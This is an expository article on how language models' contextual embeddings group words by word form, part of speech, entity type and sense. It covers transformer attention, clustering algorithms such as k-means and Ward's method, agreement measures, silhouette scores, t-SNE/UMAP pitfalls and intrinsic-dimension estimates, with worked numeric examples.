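# Clusters in contextual embedding spaces: how language models group words by part of speech, entity type and sense

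## Words, contexts and the vectors a language model builds

A contextual embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text. "Bank" therefore gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about deposits. Each vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Occurrences of the same word tend to lie near one another in this space. To varying degrees, nouns also lie near other nouns, names of people near other names of people, and uses of a word near others with the same meaning. Researchers study these groupings to find out what a model has learned about language and, more recently, to change what it produces.

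### One vector for each word form

Representing words as points predates today's language models. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the method now known as word2vec, which learns vectors by prediction. In one version, a small network takes a word and predicts the words a few places to either side. In the other, it takes the surrounding words and predicts the one in the middle. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the predictions, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Vector arithmetic can also capture some relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" often gives a point whose nearest word is "smallest".

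These embeddings are static, meaning that each word form, such as "bank", has a single vector for all its uses. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, call the resulting problem meaning conflation. It also affects other words. The vector for "mouse" has to be near those for both rodents and computer equipment, which pulls "rat" and "screen" towards each other even though their meanings are unrelated. About 83% of the 155,000 words in WordNet, a lexical database described below, have only one sense and so don't have this problem. But frequent words tend to have several senses, so the problem is worse in running text than this figure suggests.

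*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) showed the benefit of giving each occurrence of a word its own vector. In GloVe, another static method, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mix of verbs and nouns mainly related to sport. The paper's model, ELMo, computed its vectors from the whole sentence. "Play" in a baseball report had a neighbour in a sentence praising a player's all-round "excellent play", while "play" in a sentence about Broadway had one in a sentence about actors with roles in a successful play.

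### "Bank" in two sentences

ELMo was a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word. Nearly all later models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Two sentences from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) can illustrate how a transformer works: "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank".

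A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. A common word such as "bank" is one token, but rarer words are split into several, and researchers then have to decide which piece's vector should represent the word. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama-3.1 splits "corkscrew" into three pieces, and *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to a model's vectors, uses the vector of the last piece, "crew". That is a sensible choice for a model that processes text from left to right, because only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word.

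Next the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned in training. The table has one row for "bank", so the word starts with the same vector in both sentences. In the smaller version of BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*, the row holds 768 numbers. BERT adds a vector for the token's position in the text and another for which of two input passages it belongs to. The two vectors for "bank" are still identical after this step, because it is the sixth word in both sentences.

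The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector in two steps. The first is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. From each token's current vector the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To revise "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with each token's key (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and turns these scores into weights:

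weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in each key. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled scores in the first sentence are 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" and 0 for each of the other four words. In the output for "bank", "river" then has a weight of about 0.52, "bank" 0.19 and the other words 0.07 each. The original transformer ran eight such computations in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

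The second step is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. The vector for "bank" therefore retains information from its starting value while gaining information from "river" in one sentence and from "deposited" and "money" in the other. After the twelve layers of the smaller BERT, the two occurrences of "bank" have clearly different vectors. Internal vectors like these are called activations. A contextual embedding is the activation at a word's position in a chosen layer, and the choice of layer matters a good deal.

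The shared starting point lets experiments isolate the effect of context. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, collect occurrences of words such as "bank" from Wikipedia articles on banking and on rivers. Since the starting vectors differ at most by position, any gap between the two groups in later layers has to come from context. Such a gap can appear after one layer. Coenen, Reif and colleagues, in *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, plotted BERT's vectors at that point and found that occurrences of "class" already formed groups by meaning. Occurrences of "happy", which has one sense, lay along a spiral in order of their position in the sentence.

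### Encoders and decoders

The two main families of transformers differ in which tokens attention can use. In an encoder such as BERT, attention can use the whole text, both before and after each word. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides.

A decoder blocks attention to later tokens and is trained to predict the next token. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way on 40GB of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are also decoders. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) gives the example "I accessed the bank account". An encoder uses "account" to build its vector for "bank", while the only context a decoder has for "bank" is "I accessed the". A word near the start of a sentence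 has very little context in a decoder. Marques and colleagues warn that a decoder is not necessarily less sensitive to context just because it separates the uses of a word less well than an encoder.

The decoder's task of predicting the next word also affects its last layers, where the vector at "bank" may describe the following word as much as "bank" itself. The EEG study assumed this effect without measuring it, and so took its contextual vectors from layer 20 of Llama's 32 layers instead of the last.

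Most of the early evidence on clusters comes from encoders, above all BERT, while most current models are decoders. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, call decoder-only modelling dominant. Encoders are still widely used, and Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, report 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone. The two families are hard to compare because the models usually differ in size and training data as well. To control for this, Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and varied only the direction of attention and the training task within each pair. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion on a test of inference between sentences, even after the decoder had received extra training as an encoder. The original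 training task evidently has a lasting effect, so a pattern found in BERT needs checking in Llama before anyone relies on it there. Some recent studies cover both families; *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), for instance, examines two encoders and two decoders.

### Part of speech, entity type and word sense

Researchers need labels from outside the model to say that a group of vectors belongs together because of grammar or meaning. One occurrence of a word can have several labels. In "She joined the Bank of England", the token "Bank" is a proper noun, part of an organisation's name, and used in its financial sense.

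Part of speech is the grammatical class of a word, such as noun, verb or preposition. Peters and colleagues took their part-of-speech labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text that includes articles from the Wall Street Journal. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* uses an automatic tagger, which makes far more text usable but adds some errors.

An entity type is the kind of thing that a name or expression refers to. The CoNLL 2003 data, which consist of Reuters news stories, have four types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. OntoNotes, a larger corpus of news, conversation and web text, has eighteen, some of which cover dates, percentages and sums of money rather than names. London and the Thames are both locations in CoNLL, but in OntoNotes London belongs to a separate type for countries and other places that have governments. A model could therefore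 separate the types well under one scheme and poorly under the other.

Word senses usually come from WordNet, a database that Miller (1995) describes. It represents each sense by the set of synonyms that share it and contains more than 166,000 pairs of a word form and a sense. Some of its distinctions are fine. WordNet 3.0 lists ten senses for the noun "bank", with separate entries for the financial institution and the building it occupies. SemCor is a collection of texts, mostly from the Brown Corpus of American English, in which annotators marked words with their WordNet senses. Coenen and colleagues count 33,362 senses in it. When they kept only words with at least two senses, each occurring at least twice, 8,542 senses remained, so about three quarters of the senses can't be used to compare one sense of a word with another.

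Marques and colleagues avoid hand labelling by using the topic of an article as the label for a word's sense. This takes little work, but the label can be wrong, as when an article on banking mentions a river bank. Dictionary senses have a deeper problem as a standard. Lexicographers identify them by collecting occurrences of a word and grouping them by context, and Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar cite the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's suggestion that senses are abstractions over these groups rather than objects in their own right. If so, a model is not necessarily wrong when its groupings differ from WordNet's.

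### Distance, angle and projection

The most familiar measure of how far apart two vectors lie is Euclidean distance, the straight line between them: square the difference in each coordinate, add the squares and take the root. Work on embeddings more often uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus this figure. Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, give made-up vectors for "bank" that begin 0.9, −0.2, 1.6 in "open a bank account" and −1.9, −0.4, 0.1 in "on the river bank". For those three numbers alone, the Euclidean distance is about 3.2 and the cosine similarity about −0.41.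 Doubling the second vector would change the distance but not the cosine. Marques and colleagues prefer cosine because it ignores length, which varies with a token's frequency and its position in the text, neither of which has much to do with meaning.

Distances in real models are smaller than those in the slides. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured the cosine distance between two occurrences of the same word with unrelated meanings, for about 160 pairs in each of three decoders. The figures are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two decoders.

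| Model | Layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors for the two occurrences move apart up to the middle of the network and then move partly back together. It is less clear how much of the distance is due to meaning. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder has processed only "The" before "bank". Its vector for "bank" therefore cannot contain anything about a river, and the distance from "bank" in a sentence about deposits must come from something else. As a check, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences in Llama, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, with a median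 of 0.22 in the middle layers. But the reordered sentences share all their words, unlike the "bank" sentences, so a better baseline would be two occurrences with the same meaning in different sentences. A baseline is especially important because the vectors in many models point in a narrow range of directions (they lack isotropy), which makes even unrelated words look similar.

Researchers often use principal component analysis to show 768-dimensional vectors on a flat map. The method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The map plots each vector by its first two components and discards the rest. With several hundred dimensions, the first two components often account for only a small share of the variation, so groups that overlap on the map may be well apart in the full space. Marques and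 colleagues therefore compute separation from the full vectors and use the map only for illustration. When they compare two layers, they fit the components to both at once, because separate maps would have different axes and points could seem to move when they had not.

Contextual vectors group most strongly by word form. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the share of each word occurrence's nearest neighbours that are the same word form. In early and middle layers, nearly all of them are. By the final layers, the share drops to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the samples with the most varied vocabulary, which is still about a thousand times the share expected by chance. Grouping by grammar, entity type or sense therefore has to appear within these groups of identical words or in how the groups are arranged. A region is a part of the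 space where vectors with one label predominate. It is a cluster only if sparser space separates it from the rest, which takes dedicated measures to establish. The open questions are which labels have regions of their own, how sharp the borders are, and whether knowing where the regions lie lets anyone describe or alter what a model computes.

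## How clusters are found and measured

Most studies of how a model groups words follow the same procedure. The researcher collects occurrences of words, runs the text through the model, extracts a vector for each occurrence at one layer, and uses an algorithm to sort the vectors into groups. The researcher then compares the groups with labels such as part of speech or sense.

Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, carried out all but the last step with the 12-layer BERT. Each collection of text yielded between 75,000 and 250,000 vectors, which an algorithm sorted into 50 clusters. Berger built an interface for browsing the clusters instead of using labels. Three graduate students tried it on a book about Scottish cathedrals and abbeys, and between them they found clusters of nouns and adjectives, dates, and words for parts of buildings. The main alternative to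 clustering is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict labels from the vectors. Berger objects that probes only test for categories the researcher already has in mind.

Several choices made before clustering can each change the result. One is the layer, since groups that exist at layer 9 may be gone by layer 12. Another is which vector to use for a word split into pieces. Berger uses the last piece's vector, while others use the first piece's or average them all. The choice of which occurrences to cluster probably matters most, because vectors group so strongly by word form that clustering a mixed text may recover little else. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, warn that clustering tends to pick up dominant features of this kind and miss subtler ones. It is therefore better to study senses by clustering the occurrences of one word at a time.

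### k-means

The algorithm Berger used, k-means, needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centres, often k of the vectors picked at random. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, the centroid. It repeats these two steps until no vector changes cluster. No round can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids:

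sum of squares = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

Here μ(x) is the centroid of the cluster that contains x, and the sum runs over all vectors.

For example, k-means with k = 2 might be run on six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with poorly chosen starting centres at 0 and 1. In the first round, only the point at 0 is assigned to the first centre. The other five are assigned to the second, which moves to their average, 6. The points at 1 and 2 are now closer to the first centre and join its cluster. The centres move to 1 and 9, and the algorithm stops with a sum of squared distances of 4.

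K-means doesn't always recover from a bad start, so Berger ran it from several starts and kept the result with the lowest sum of squares. A more basic limitation is that k-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. If the six points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gap is gone, but the best grouping for k = 2 is 0–2 and 3–5 and its sum of squares is again 4, so neither the grouping nor the sum shows the change.

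### Ward's method

Ward's method builds a tree of clusters from the bottom up, so the analyst can choose their number afterwards. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, set out the steps. Each of the n vectors starts as its own cluster. At every step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squares. For clusters A and B, with sizes n_A and n_B and centroids μ_A and μ_B, the added amount is:

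cost(A, B) = n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

After n − 1 mergers, only one cluster is left. Cutting the tree before the last merger gives two clusters, cutting it one step earlier gives three, and so on.

For the six points with a gap, the five mergers increase the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 96. The large final increase is a good reason to stop at two clusters. For the evenly spaced points, several possible first mergers give the same increase, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. One possible sequence joins 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, adding 0.5 each time. It then joins the first two pairs, adding 4, and finally joins the remaining two clusters, 0–3 and 4–5, adding 12. The increases still grow, but much less sharply than for the points with a gap.

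K-means can find a better grouping, with a sum of squares of 5.5. Ward's method never undoes a merger, and *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) points out that choosing the merger that adds least to the sum of squares at each step may not lead to the best clustering overall. Murtagh and Legendre explain that people accept this because searching for the best clustering would take exponentially longer as the data grows.

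Unequal group sizes cause a different problem. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) gives an example with three groups on a line, the first with 4n points and the other two with n each. Ward's criterion is lower for merging the two small groups (18n) than for merging the large group with its neighbour (20n), so the method merges the small ones. Yet the formula implies that the small groups are 6 units apart and the large group is only 5 from its neighbour. The method's tendency towards balanced trees, which *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) counts as a practical advantage, is a drawback here. Labels in real text have very unequal frequencies, so rare ones may share a cluster while a frequent one is spread over several.

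Both algorithms use squared Euclidean distance. Murtagh and Legendre found that a widely used function in the statistics language R gave Ward's result only if the user squared the distances first, and that skipping this step could produce a very different tree. Analysts who prefer cosine similarity can scale every vector to length 1 beforehand. The squared distance between two such vectors, a and b, is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so the nearest pairs by one measure are also the nearest by the other.

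No single number of clusters is correct in general. Setting it to the number of labels builds part of the expected answer into the test. A much larger number can reveal unexpected categories, but it also splits the expected ones, and measures of agreement differ in how they treat such splits.

### Agreement between clusters and labels

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of occurrences. Let N be the number of all possible pairs, P_label the number that share a label, P_cluster the number that share a cluster, and P_both the number that share both. In the form given by Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, the index is:

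ARI = (P_both − E) / ((P_label + P_cluster) / 2 − E), where E = P_label × P_cluster / N

E is the expected value of P_both for random clusters of the same sizes. A perfect match therefore scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

Suppose the evenly spaced points at 0, 1 and 2 are nouns and those at 3, 4 and 5 are verbs. Ward's method puts points 0 to 3 in one cluster and points 4 and 5 in the other. Of the 15 pairs, 6 share a label, 7 share a cluster and 4 share both. E is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the index is 1.2 / 3.7, or about 0.32. The one misplaced verb lowers the score from 1 to 0.32, partly because the example is so small.

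B-cubed works with single occurrences instead of pairs. The precision of an occurrence is the share of its cluster that has its label, and its recall is the share of its label that is in its cluster:

precision(i) = |C(i) ∩ L(i)| / |C(i)|

recall(i) = |C(i) ∩ L(i)| / |L(i)|

C(i) is the set of occurrences in the same cluster as i, and L(i) is the set with the same label as i. Both sets include i. The misplaced verb at 3, for example, has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/3. Overall precision and recall are averages over all occurrences, and their harmonic mean (F1) combines them into one score.

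B-cubed scores can also be averaged over the occurrences of one label, which is how Michael and colleagues examine entity types. High recall for "person" means that most names of people are in a few clusters, and high precision means that those clusters contain little else. Neither figure is useful alone. Van Staden (2024) notes in *Pointwise Metrics for Clustering Evaluation* that giving each item its own cluster guarantees perfect precision, and putting everything in one cluster guarantees perfect recall. The table gives the scores for both extremes on the six evenly spaced points.

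| Clusters | Adjusted Rand | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 and 3–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–3 and 4–5 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| All six together | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Each point alone | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Researchers disagree about which measure is better. *Towards a Fully Unsupervised Framework for Intent Induction in Customer Support Dialogues* (2023) favours B-cubed because it is the only measure that satisfies an earlier, published list of requirements. Gösgens and colleagues object that the list omits an important requirement, that random groupings get a fixed score. Adjusted Rand meets it, but B-cubed does not. The last two rows of the table show a similar problem, since both groupings are uninformative but their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.50. Scores for uninformative groupings also vary in real data. When Michael and colleagues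 put everything in a single cluster, F1 was 0.23 for entity types and 0.11 for grammatical relations, so a raw B-cubed score needs to be reported with this kind of baseline.

The adjusted Rand index gives more weight to errors in large clusters, because misplacing one member of a cluster of size k creates k − 1 wrong pairs. In a corpus with many nouns, the score mainly reflects how well the nouns are clustered. B-cubed scores computed for each label are better for evaluating rare categories.

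The choice of measure can decide which clustering method looks best. Gösgens and colleagues compared two algorithms for grouping news articles by event. One scored higher on the adjusted Rand index and the other on the unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs on which clusters and labels agree. An online experiment with the news service's users supported the algorithm with the higher adjusted score.

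### Regions and clusters

A perfect agreement score doesn't show that the labels form separate clusters rather than adjoining regions. The best k-means grouping of the evenly spaced points matches their labels exactly, even though there are no gaps between the groups. Likewise, a classifier can draw boundaries between labels even when no gaps lie along those boundaries.

The silhouette score comes closer to measuring gaps. It can assess an algorithm's clusters or, as in Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, groups defined by labels. For each vector i, let a(i) be its mean distance to the other members of its group. Then compute its mean distance to the members of every other group, and let b(i) be the smallest of these means. The score is:

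s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Each vector's silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and the scores are usually averaged over all vectors. The average is high when groups are compact and far apart. A vector's score is negative when the vector is closer, on average, to the members of another group than to those of its own.

If three nouns lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and three verbs at 8, 9 and 10, the noun at 2 is on average 1.5 from the other nouns and 7 from the verbs, so its silhouette score is (7 - 1.5) / 7, or 0.79. The nouns at 0 and 1 score 0.83 and 0.88. The verbs have the same three scores by symmetry, so the mean is about 0.83. If the verbs are at 3, 4 and 5 instead, the noun at 2 is on average 2 from the verbs, so its score drops to 0.25 and the mean falls to about 0.51. The nouns and verbs are still as separable as before, since a boundary at 2.5 divides them perfectly in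 both cases.

Even so, 0.51 is a high score for points with no gap between them, and by a common rule of thumb it would count as reasonable evidence of clusters. For a very large number of evenly spaced points cut in the middle, the mean rises to about 0.63. The silhouette compares average distances and doesn't measure whether the space between groups is empty. In high dimensions the opposite problem is common, because distances become more alike and well-defined clusters can have low scores. The score is most useful for comparing layers or labels within one model, and less useful as a test with a fixed threshold.

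It is better to test the two claims with different tools. In *How does BERT capture semantics?*, Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020) study the senses of ambiguous words this way. They look for regions with a linear classifier, and for gaps with clustering algorithms that determine the number of clusters from the data.

### Why linear separation is easy in high dimensions

A linear classifier divides vectors with a flat boundary, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. No single point on a line can separate a verb at 1 from nouns at 0 and 2. If a second dimension places the verb off the line that contains the nouns, a straight line can separate it from them. Each added dimension gives the classifier more ways to separate the vectors.

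A linear classifier on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has 769 parameters, one weight per dimension and an offset. Unless the vectors line up in some special way, it can perfectly separate up to 769 of them however they are split into two groups, even at random. Few words have that many labelled occurrences in a corpus such as SemCor, so perfect separation of the training vectors is no evidence that BERT encodes the labels.

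In an extreme case, all the vectors are the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. This is possible for n points in n − 1 dimensions. Since a(i) and b(i) are then equal, the silhouette is exactly 0 for every grouping with at least two points in each group. Yet a flat boundary can split the points into any two groups. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma note in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that many high-dimensional datasets come close to this arrangement.

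The main safeguard against memorisation is to measure the classifier's accuracy on occurrences it has not seen, because a classifier that has memorised random labels will do no better than chance on new vectors. Yenicelik and colleagues do this and also reduce their vectors to between 10 and 100 principal components before training. Success on new occurrences is good evidence of regions, but it does not show whether gaps separate them.

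### What t-SNE and UMAP plots can show

Many published pictures of word clusters are made with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Both are designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, even though this distorts distances. Principal component analysis instead projects the vectors onto fixed axes.

The first step of t-SNE is to compute how strongly each point i counts every other point j as a neighbour:

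p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers all points except i. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. The method averages each pair's weights in the two directions and computes similar weights for the points on the map. It then moves those points until the two sets of weights match as well as possible. UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but with different formulas.

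Such plots are good at revealing clusters that exist in the data. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the two methods as among the most successful for this purpose, and Bergam and colleagues cite proofs that t-SNE separates sufficiently compact, well-separated groups. But a cluster in a plot does not prove that there is one in the data, because very different data can produce the same plot.

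Adding a constant c to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator of the weights by the same factor, exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose that all distances are 1 within two groups and 2 between them, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns these distances into 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the silhouette to about 0.01. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. They also built a weakly clustered version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's, and UMAP produced similar clusters for both, though in different positions. The order of the distances was the same in both datasets, so the plots were accurate about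 which points were nearest to which but misleading about how much nearer they were.

Maps can also show overlapping groups as separate. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions and ran t-SNE on them. With a perplexity of 50, t-SNE moved points from the overlap into one group or the other, which made the border look much clearer than it was. With a perplexity of 5, it also broke the data into many small false clusters. In a collection of photographs, images that a classifier could not confidently label ended up inside well-separated clusters. A word used in a sense between two others could presumably be misplaced in the same way. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP, too, needlessly separated groups in data on chimpanzee cells. An author can also make the same vectors look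 more or less clustered by changing a t-SNE setting called exaggeration, which controls how strongly neighbours attract each other. According to *Cluster and then Embed*, low values give more distinct clusters and high values emphasise the connections between them.

A plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clusters, and added one point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In a test with a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points could halve the t-SNE map's silhouette score, measured by the articles' topics, even though the articles' own vectors had not changed. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain points placed this way.

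## Regions for individual words and parts of speech

Contextual embeddings cluster most strongly by word form. This complicates any study of parts of speech, because a region full of prepositions may just be a few tight groups of "of", "in" and "to". To interpret such a region, we need to know how closely the occurrences of a single word cluster, and in which layers.

### How close a word's occurrences stay

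*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for all pairs of a word's occurrences at one layer. For example, the test data include a sentence about a dog running on a road and another about a dog trying to reach some bacon on its back. The self-similarity of "dog" would be 1 if these contexts had no effect on its vector, and it is lower when context changes the vector more.

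The raw figure needs a baseline, since the vectors in many models point in similar directions. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words at the same layer:

adjusted self-similarity = mean cosine within the word − mean cosine between random words

By this measure, occurrences of the same word became less alike towards the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the least self-similar, although they are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to matter more than the number of its meanings. GPT-2's last layer had the lowest scores, but the adjustment makes them hard to interpret. Randomly chosen words there have a similarity of almost 1, so the adjusted score cannot be much above 0,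 however tightly a word's occurrences group together.

Another weakness of cosine similarity in these models is that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the result because their values are so much larger than the rest (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021, *All Bark and No Bite*).

In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether the occurrences of a word form cluster together. They treated all occurrences of a word form as one group and computed silhouette scores in the last layer of the larger BERT model, using distances to each group's centroid to save computation. The mean score was only 0.06. About 26% of occurrences had negative scores, meaning they were closer to another word's centroid than to their own word's. For 10% of word forms, every occurrence had a negative score. Words with more entries in Wiktionary scored lower, as expected if ambiguity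 lowers scores, but many occurrences of words with a single meaning also had negative scores.

Some of the scatter had nothing to do with meaning. BERT adds a vector to each token to show which of two input passages it belongs to, and Mickus and colleagues found that this vector leaves a trace even in the last layer. The test was also strict, since an occurrence could score below zero if just one of a very large number of other centroids was closer. About three quarters of occurrences still scored above zero, far more than a random arrangement would give. The study covered only the last layer, where later work also finds the weakest grouping.

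### Nearest neighbours of the same word

The most thorough evidence on word forms comes from *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Its samples are passages of four consecutive Wikipedia sentences, cut off at a random noun in the fourth, so the noun is the last word the model processes and follows at least three sentences of context. The experiment has eleven conditions with 10,000 samples each, ranging from a single noun that ends every sample to a different noun for each sample. Intermediate conditions include 25 nouns with 400 samples each and 100 nouns with 100 each. The main model is Qwen3-8B, and seven other decoders with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters serve as checks.

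For each occurrence of a noun with m samples, the study finds the m − 1 nearest neighbours, one for each other occurrence of the noun, and calculates the share that are the same noun. Unlike a linear classifier, this test is sensitive to gaps between the words' clusters. Suppose one word has occurrences at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and another at 8, 9 and 10. Every point's two nearest neighbours belong to the same word as the point, so the share is 1. If the second word moves to 3, 4 and 5, the point at 2 has 1 and 3 as its nearest neighbours, the point at 3 has 2 and 4, and the share drops to 0.83.

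In early and middle layers, the share was close to 1 in every condition. Each occurrence of a noun was therefore closer to almost all other occurrences of that noun than to any occurrence of a different noun, as expected if each noun forms its own cluster. The test's difficulty varies between conditions. With 25 nouns, all 399 neighbours have to match, but there is plenty of empty space between the nouns. With 5,000 nouns, the space is much more crowded, but only the nearest neighbour has to match.

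The later decline, to between 0.2 and 0.4 in samples with many different nouns, fits with a shift from processing context to predicting the next token. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, place this shift about two thirds of the way through each of three decoders.

### Intrinsic dimension and its two regimes

These tight word groups affect another common measurement, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent variables needed to describe where a set of points lies. Points along a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them. Language models' vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates but a much lower intrinsic dimension.

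Researchers often treat a high intrinsic dimension as a sign of rich or abstract representations. For example, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found a phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models and linked it to the first full linguistic abstraction of the input.

One way to estimate the dimension uses the distances from a point to its neighbours. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. Going from the (k/2)-th neighbour to the k-th doubles that number, so it multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). Solving for d gives:

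d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r_k / r_{k/2})

Here r_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour. If the 128th neighbour is 41% farther away than the 64th, d is about 2, and if it is only 7% farther away, d is about 10. The estimator in the noun experiment fits d to these distance ratios across all points.

The choice of k decides what the estimate describes. With N samples divided equally among n nouns, each noun has m = N/n samples. As long as k is smaller than m, both neighbours in the formula can be occurrences of the same noun. Given how tightly each noun's occurrences group together, they nearly always are. The estimate then describes how one word's vectors vary with context, which the study calls the local regime. Once k reaches m, the k-th neighbour has to be a different noun, because the word has only m − 1 other occurrences. Setting k = m = N/n gives the number of nouns at which the switch begins:

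n = N / k

When k/2 also reaches m, both neighbours are other nouns. In this global regime, the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged relative to one another.

With 10,000 samples and k = 128, the switch begins at 10,000 / 128, or about 78 nouns. The table applies this to five of the study's conditions. Its fourth column gives the smallest possible share of the 128 neighbours that are samples of other nouns, which is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero where this is negative.

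| Nouns | Samples per noun | Farthest neighbour that can be the same noun | Minimum share of different nouns | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 399th | 0% | Local |
| 50 | 200 | 199th | 0% | Local |
| 100 | 100 | 99th | 23% | Mixed |
| 250 | 40 | 39th | 70% | Global |
| 2,500 | 4 | 3rd | 98% | Global |

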